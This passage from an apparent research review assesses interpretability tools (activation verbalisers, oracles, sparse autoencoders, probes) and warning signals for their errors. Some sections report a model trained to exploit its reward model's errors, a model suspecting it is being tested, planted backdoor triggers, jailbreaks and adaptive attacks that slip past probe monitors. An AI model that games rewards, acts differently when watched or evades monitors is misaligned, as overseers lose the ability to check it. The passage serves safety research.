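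An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove the noise. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (-1, 0) or down (0, -1). The true activation is (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each number. From the noisy copy alone, right and up are about equally likely, and the best guess is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. A description saying that the activation is horizontal rules out up and down, so the best guess becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01. Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many noise levels.

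The table compares the two methods using the autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves.

| Model | Bad claims: standard | Bad claims: Flow-NLA | Classification: standard | Classification: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced bad claims and writing defects without making the descriptions much less useful, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The new reward measures how well the text predicts the activation, so it can still favour a false claim that improves the prediction. Lek and colleagues also switched to scoring descriptions with an averaged version of the reconstructor during training, and they acknowledge that the new objective may not be the only cause of the improvement.

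### Claims that the source text can't settle

A claim with no support in the source text could still be true of the model's internal state. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A judge that saw only the prompt might have marked "the user's first language is Russian" as unsupported, even though the model appeared to represent this.

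The study by Lek and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because its percentages exclude claims about hidden computation and future text, which the source-support judge skipped. The percentages therefore measure how accurately the descriptions report the input, not how accurately they report the model's beliefs or plans, which is what most users want to know. Some claims counted as unsupported could also reflect associations that the activation contained, but that explanation is hard to defend for "Kristopher Ellis", because the text gives a different name.

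Denamganaï tested whether the autoencoders' descriptions revealed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could recover this information from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and automated readers could extract little about it from them. The test covers only one kind of fact about the model's processing, in two fairly small models, but it shows that a description can omit important information in the activation.

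Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better results on whether a model suspects that it is being tested. For 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of such descriptions rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, though the researchers caution that the rate doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

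### Results on unfamiliar inputs

Verbalisers can read unfamiliar activations surprisingly well. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had been given additional training, which the oracles' own training did not cover. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to identify facts such as a person's favourite food using activations from a prompt that gave only the person's name. It was right about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

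These results show that oracles can read information that is not in the text. But the oracle was wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five, and a user who didn't know the word would have had no easy way to tell. Confidence scores can help somewhat.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that verbalisers can mix true and invented details. The researchers trained three kinds of question-answering verbaliser, including an activation oracle, on ordinary texts such as news and encyclopedia articles, then tested them on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The verbalisers identified the patient's sex 99 to 100 percent of the time and the main complaint about half the time. They gave the correct name in at most 9 percent of cases and invented one in 87 to 99 percent.

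One method first tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. It invented names in only 6 to 10 percent of cases, but it gave the right name in at most 3 percent, so its main advantage was that it usually gave no name. After further training to improve its reconstructions, it identified the patient's sex 70 percent of the time, no better than a model that had no information about the patient. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the verbalisers invented names in familiar kinds of text, so the unfamiliar medical setting may not be the main cause. Asking for a name may prompt an invented one in any setting.

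The choice of layer can also hide information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle revealed the motive to exploit these errors, and automated auditors using that autoencoder could find the motive without seeing the training data. Descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer often included individual habits that came from the motive, but not the motive itself.

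### Do these tools help predict behaviour?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with a benchmark called CHIVE, short for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits". They built it in four steps:

1. They ran a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 responses to each.
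2. A second model looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. An automated investigator edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.
4. Another model judged how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

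Each question in the benchmark is whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. The benchmark excludes edits with intermediate effects. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In some runs, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

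None of the three tools improved Claude's predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after an automated search for better ways to use the tools. The tools sometimes pointed Claude to the right cause, but these gains were offset by cases in which they missed the cause or misled Claude.

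The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the conversation already contained both. The predictor needed the connection between them, and the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This may explain why the same kinds of tool did well in audits of models with hidden motives or secret words. In those audits, the tool's output contained an idea that was easy to notice because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause was one of many details in the prompt that could have mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also reviewed four published cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

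CHIVE does not test the situations in which these tools might be most useful. Its correct answers come from editing prompts, so anyone who can run the model can find them without an interpretability tool. A commentary in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, argues that the tools are more useful when such experiments are impractical. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model avoided causing serious harm only because it suspected it was being tested, but a realistic test in which a model could do serious harm is hard to build. The post still recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

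## Warning signals that can be computed while the tool runs

A verbaliser's description reads equally well whether it is true or false, and a probe's score or an SAE's list of latents doesn't show whether it is wrong either. A warning signal is useful if it is usually higher when the output is wrong. Many studies instead test whether the signal is higher on unfamiliar inputs, which is easier. But unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, as the new medical specialties were for the probes of Mishra and colleagues, and a tool can also misread an input that looks familiar.

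### Confidence and deferral

The cheapest signal is the tool's own score. A probe's score usually falls near the decision threshold when the evidence is mixed, and a developer can pass those cases to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues did this with their Gemini probes, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, accept the probe's verdict that the prompt is harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask a language model to classify the prompt
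- if s ≥ τ₂, accept the probe's verdict that the prompt is harmful

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The cost of pairing it with a second classifier therefore depends almost entirely on how often the probe defers to that classifier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second classifier, deferring about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Even a pair that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash.

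If d is the share of prompts deferred, then

error of the pair = (1 − d) × probe's error on the prompts it keeps + d × language model's error on the deferred prompts

The probe and language model together can beat Flash only if the probe is more accurate than Flash on the prompts it keeps. The formula also implies that if the probe defers 8 percent of prompts and is wrong on 1 percent of the rest, the pair's error is at least 0.92 percent, however good the language model is. This is because the probe doesn't defer prompts that it misclassifies with an extreme score, so the language model can't correct them.

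In the (a, 3b) example, the misread input (1, −3) scores −8, while real negatives score −10. If each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the real negatives' scores spread around −10 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. To defer half of the misread inputs, a developer would have to set τ₁ at −8, which would also defer about 10 percent of the real negatives. A developer looking at validation data from the training source would see no reason to do this, because every validation example with a score near −8 really is negative.

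An attacker can also look for such inputs deliberately. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps changing a prompt until it gets through.

Another option is to combine the probe with a signal that needs no training, such as the probability the model gave to its own answer (the sequence probability). Stacey and colleagues tested four such hybrids in ProbeDrift. One had beaten the sequence probability in the leave-one-out setting, but its PRR fell from 0.59 to −0.14 when it was trained on one dataset from the same task, while the PRR of the sequence probability did not change. The hybrid therefore still depended on the probe's score enough to be affected by its errors.

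Stacey and colleagues used these tests to design a simple method called Hybrid Back-Off, which they report is substantially more robust. Any method that falls back on the sequence probability still needs that probability to be informative, and it was not informative on long answers.

### Distance from familiar activations

A distance check ignores the tool's output and asks how far an activation lies from those the tool was fitted on. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

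D = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the familiar activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a small deviation in a direction where activations vary little can count for more than a large deviation where they vary a lot.

This works well in the (a, 3b) example, where the probe's confidence gave no useful warning about the input (1, −3). The training activations lie close to the line through (1, 3) and (−1, −3), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 around it. The input is about 1.9 from the line, or 3.8 standard deviations. Its squared distance, D², is about 15, compared with an average of 2 for familiar activations, and 14.4 of that 15 comes from the departure from the line.

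Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, and ordinary variation across them can hide a warning signal. If familiar activations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance, D², has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). For d = 4,096, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90. A departure that adds about 14 to D² therefore raises it by only 0.16 standard deviations. D² would detect this departure with an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

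An activation in 4,096 dimensions must move about 13.5 standard deviations along a single direction to raise D² by two standard deviations. Moving 0.21 standard deviations along every direction has the same effect. The full distance is therefore better at detecting slight changes spread over the whole activation than a large change in one concept, although the change in one concept may be what misleads the probe.

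Measuring fewer directions makes the departure from the training line detectable again, if they include the direction of that departure. Over ten directions, the standard deviation of D² is about 4.5, so an extra 14 would stand out. Measuring only the direction the probe reads would not work here, because the departure is at right angles to it.

Some shifts change activations broadly enough to detect. In their small, 512-dimensional GPT-2 model, Suresh and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to separate clean children's stories from stories with typos. The AUROC was 0.98 with typos in 80 percent of the words and 0.76 with typos in 20 percent.

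Giving trained probes such distances has not made them robust. Stacey and colleagues tested two probes that use density-based features, which measure how typical an activation is. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had PRRs of 0.30 and 0.47 on their own datasets, and between −0.15 and 0.35 under shifts.

To check activation patching, *reward-lens* fits a normal distribution to each component's activations on ordinary text. By default, it flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from that distribution is above 2. The paper describes this threshold as being in standard deviations and mentions no correction for the number of dimensions. Both models it studies have 4,096-dimensional activations. In that many dimensions, an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64, give or take 0.7, so a threshold of 2 would flag practically everything.

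The library then calls a flagged patch harmless if it changes the model's score by less than 10 percent of the original difference between the two texts, and pernicious otherwise. Its reliability score is

reliability = 1 − (number of pernicious patches / number of components)

If the check flags every patch, this score no longer depends on distance and becomes the share of components with small effects, so a researcher who correctly finds many important components gets a low reliability score. Comparing (D² − d)/√(2d) with 2 would be a better rule, though it would still miss a large change along one direction. The estimated covariance matrix also has no inverse unless the researcher collects at least 4,097 activations or adds a correction.

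Even a correct distance check can't establish that a patch worked through the model's normal mechanism, as Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed.

### Reconstruction error and active latents

An SAE provides two possible signals besides its labelled latents. One is the reconstruction error, which attribution graphs display as error nodes. The other is the active count, which may rise when no small set of latents fits the activation. Suresh and colleagues combined the two ideas in an energy score:

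energy = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

D is now the SAE's dictionary, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often latent i fires on the training data. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires one time in ten gets a weight of 2.2, and one that fires one time in a thousand gets 6.9. The formula multiplies each latent's weight by its strength, so one strong, rare latent can raise the energy as much as several weak ones.

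The energy score would catch the sick horse from the earlier example, because the squared error was 64 for the horse and 0 for the hospital patient. The warning would be weaker if the missing concept were closer to the existing latent, because the SAE would assign more of the concept to the wrong latent and leave a smaller error. With a cosine of 0.95 instead of 0.6, the SAE would assign about 90 percent of the concept's squared length to human medicine, and the squared error would fall to about 10.

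In the small GPT-2 model, the energy score detected stories with typos in 20 percent of the words with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With typos in 80 percent of the words, which a reader would notice without an SAE, the energy score's AUROC was 0.999. A threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean stories flagged 99.8 percent of these heavily damaged stories and 2.3 percent of the clean ones. If one story in a hundred were damaged this way, only about 30 percent of the alarms would be correct.

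The energy score also varies with style, averaging 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. In Llama-3.1-8B, stories with typos in 80 percent of the words averaged 859 and clean ones 772, but the two groups overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama's much broader training data made typos less unusual.

These experiments test whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the SAE describes it wrongly. When the researchers retrained their SAE from three other random starting points, the energy scores were almost the same, even though such SAEs tend to learn different latents. This makes the energy score a more dependable measure of novelty, but also suggests that the score contains little information about whether any particular latent is right.

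Another experiment looked at failures of the language model. Typos in 75 percent of the words in exam questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 percent, while the number of active latents rose by up to about 10 percent. This comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show that the questions with the most extra latents were the ones Llama got wrong.

In the other experiment, Suresh and colleagues tried to tell whether individual jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had succeeded. A detector that used only the count of extra active latents was right 67.8 percent of the time, which is better than chance but too weak for judging a single prompt. A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that the SAE failed, because an SAE could describe the model's behaviour perfectly well in that case.

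The active count is useless as a signal for TopK SAEs, where it is fixed. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look instead at which latents are active. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and stored the average latent strengths for each class. For a new image, they take the class the classifier predicts, compare the image's latents z with that class's average μ in each layer, and average the results:

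score = average over layers of (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

A low score means the image activates an unusual combination of latents for its predicted class. On a vision transformer, the score detected images from eight unfamiliar datasets with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven existing methods. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the score beat the best alternative by only 0.003, and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.740.

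The vision transformer's detector performed very differently depending on how much the new images differed from familiar ones. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it missed 3.5 percent of handwritten digits but 83.8 percent of images from SSB-Hard, a dataset whose new classes closely resemble the familiar ones. Users are also more likely to believe a wrong reading when new inputs resemble familiar ones.

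Karmacharya and colleagues came closer to testing the tool's output than Suresh and colleagues did. They had a vision-language model label the latents, then check whether the labels of the most active latents fitted each of 400 familiar and unfamiliar images. The labels fitted familiar images more often, especially in later layers.

This is evidence that SAE readings get worse on unfamiliar images, but the researchers compared groups and did not check whether a low score identifies the individual images with wrong labels. The cause of a mismatch is also unclear. If the classifier mistakes a mushroom for an umbrella, a latent labelled "umbrella" doesn't fit the image but may correctly describe what the classifier represents.

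### Agreement among repeated answers

To test a warning signal properly, researchers need cases where they know whether the tool's output is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used the secret-word test of Karvonen and colleagues, in which a model has learned to hint at a word without saying it. The study covered four oracles from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 cases for each method.

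They compared five ways to measure confidence:

- the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote
- agreement, where the oracle answers 20 times with random sampling and the confidence is the share of the most common answer
- a written number, where the oracle rates its own confidence from 0 to 100
- label scoring, which asks the same question but measures the probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" out of five labels
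- forced choice, which measures the probability of each of the 20 possible words and rescales the results to add up to 1

The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
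|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless as a warning signal. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. In one example, the largest Qwen oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer at 100 percent, while agreement was 75 percent for the correct answer and 10 percent for the incorrect one. Label scoring recovered some information because it uses the oracle's probabilities for the labels, which vary even when "very high" is almost always the most likely label.

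Calibration error alone can make a poor signal look good. An oracle that is right 22 percent of the time would have a calibration error of zero if it always stated 22 percent confidence, but that constant score would not help anyone choose between its answers. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report AUROC.

Forced choice is the best method when the user knows the possible answers. It more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles, and on every oracle, the more confident half of its answers was at least 90% accurate. In free text, an oracle can give generic words such as "secret" and "password" instead of the real answer, and almost every wrong answer named none of the 20 candidates. When all 20 sampled answers missed the word, forced choice still found it about 25% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

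Forced choice adds the assumption that the list includes the right answer, which was always true in the experiment. If the right word is missing, the method still rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the oracle gives one wrong candidate a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the other 19 a probability of 1 in a million. The reported confidence in the first candidate is then 100/119, or 84 percent, even though the oracle would almost never have written that word on its own. Anyone using forced choice should also check the original probabilities.

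For free text, agreement among sampled answers was the most reliable of the methods that need no labelled data. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the oracles, and labelled examples for five secret words were enough to choose it. Ten answers gave most of the benefit of 20. With more labelled data, rescaling the probability of a single answer worked about as well as sampling 20 and took a twentieth of the compute.

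Agreement measures how consistently the oracle gives an answer, but the oracle can consistently give a false one. All 20 answers come from the same oracle and the same activations, so they share any systematic error. Accuracy also varied about tenfold between secret words, so calibration can be good on average but poor for a particular word.

An auditor looking for a hidden motive usually has no list of candidate motives and no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that such an auditor use agreement or the answer's probability only to decide which answers to check first. They also used known answers to choose the layer for three of the oracles. The largest Qwen oracle was right 6 percent of the time with activations from the middle of the model and 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through.

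### Certifying explanations separately

The signals so far apply to single outputs. Another approach is to certify in advance the conditions under which a model's explanations are reliable. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that no test of a model's predictions can establish these conditions, and they propose a separate test for explanations.

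Their proof uses two models that behave identically on all the data available for testing:

f = x₁

f′ = x₁ + W·v

The feature v is zero throughout the test data, so the two models score the same on accuracy, calibration and any other measure of their predictions. If v becomes 1 after deployment, only f′ changes its answers. Anyone who can inspect how the model responds to each feature can see the weight W. In a demonstration, the two models made the same predictions on the test data, but after v became active, f was 82 percent accurate and f′ was 41 percent accurate.

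The proposed certificate has two parts, and a user should rely on the model only where both hold. The first concerns coverage. The model returns a set of possible labels, and coverage is how often the set contains the right one. The second measures how far the model's typical feature attributions have moved from a reference profile:

instability = 1 − cos(current profile, reference profile)

Shakhovska and colleagues measured both coverage and the instability of attributions for classifiers that predict which Telegram messages people will forward widely. As the messages got further in time from the training period, coverage fell from 93 to 82 percent, while the attributions barely changed. With 300 training examples instead of 4,000, instability rose from 0.13 to 0.33 but coverage was still 91 percent, so a developer who tracked only coverage would have missed the change in the explanations.

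Researchers tested the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B by planting a trigger phrase in some of its training texts. Coverage on clean text stayed between 88 and 90 percent and so did not reveal the trigger, even though adding the phrase to an input changed the model's answer up to 99 percent of the time.

The theorem shows that testing predictions is not enough. It does not show that testing attributions is. Suppose the second model were

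f″ = x₁ + W·max(0, v − 0.5)

This model ignores small changes in v when v is near zero, so its gradient on the test data is identical to f's. The attributions would therefore not reveal that v = 1 still changes the output. Dormant pathways cause the same problem in activation patching. The instability measure also shows only whether attributions have changed from a reference. If the reference attributions were misleading, low instability means that the current ones are misleading in the same way.

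### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Internal states can sometimes distinguish models that behave the same on familiar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, correct strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while incorrect strings broke both rules. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

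Every model was at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. When tested on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested, some models accepted them and others rejected them.

Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which models would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Some attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, distinguished the positions where a string had so far closed more brackets than it had opened. Models with such a head usually followed the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar result in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Attention to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences.

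The attention patterns were useful signs of the rule, but they often did not implement it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of these heads became worse at the nesting rule, while models with another type became better, so the second type had been hindering the rule it predicted. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24, so testing the heads only on familiar strings would have revealed little about their effects on new ones.

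The prediction also relied on behaviour tests. The researchers knew the attention patterns were informative because they had compared many models' answers on the new strings. Nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a large language model that learned different rules, so the method is promising mainly for small models on tasks where the possible rules are known.

### When the activations are identical

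A warning signal computed from activations can't distinguish some wrong readings from correct ones. Suppose the activations that the tool and the signal depend on are identical in two situations, but the correct reading is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The tool gives the same output in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The signal is also the same in both, so the user gets a warning both times or neither time. Repeated sampling doesn't help, because the answers come from the same distribution in both situations.

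Warning signals can easily miss an error when the correct reading depends on facts outside the text. A security engineer and a criminal might send a model exactly the same request to test a server for weaknesses. The model computes the same activations for both, so a probe for malicious requests gives both the same verdict. Distances, reconstruction errors and confidence scores are also identical for the two requests, so they can't show which verdict is wrong.

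Facts about the model can cause the same problem. If a developer retrains only the later layers, early-layer activations stay the same for any given text, but a description such as "the model will refuse this request" may be true of the old version and false of the new one. Signals that include later-layer activations might detect the difference, so the argument limits only what a signal can detect from the activations it uses.

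Activations don't have to be exactly identical for the limit to matter. For any signal,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

where the total variation distance measures how different the activations are between cases in which the tool is right and cases in which it is wrong. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.05, a signal with a false alarm rate of 5 percent can detect at most 10 percent of the errors. The misread input in the (a, 3b) example is a much easier case, because its activation is far from the training data and a good detector could find it.

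When the activations don't contain the answer, the user has to look elsewhere. Running the retrained model on the request shows whether it refuses. For the security request, someone has to find out who sent it, or investigate and label it.

Labelling a small random sample of new inputs can reveal that a tool is often wrong. If it is wrong on 10 percent of them, checking 29 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong on 1 percent, the same chance requires 299 checks. Random checks are inefficient for a monitor that looks for rare attacks, because almost all the labelled examples will be harmless. Developers have to construct difficult cases instead, as Kramár and colleagues did when they hid harmful requests among code repositories.
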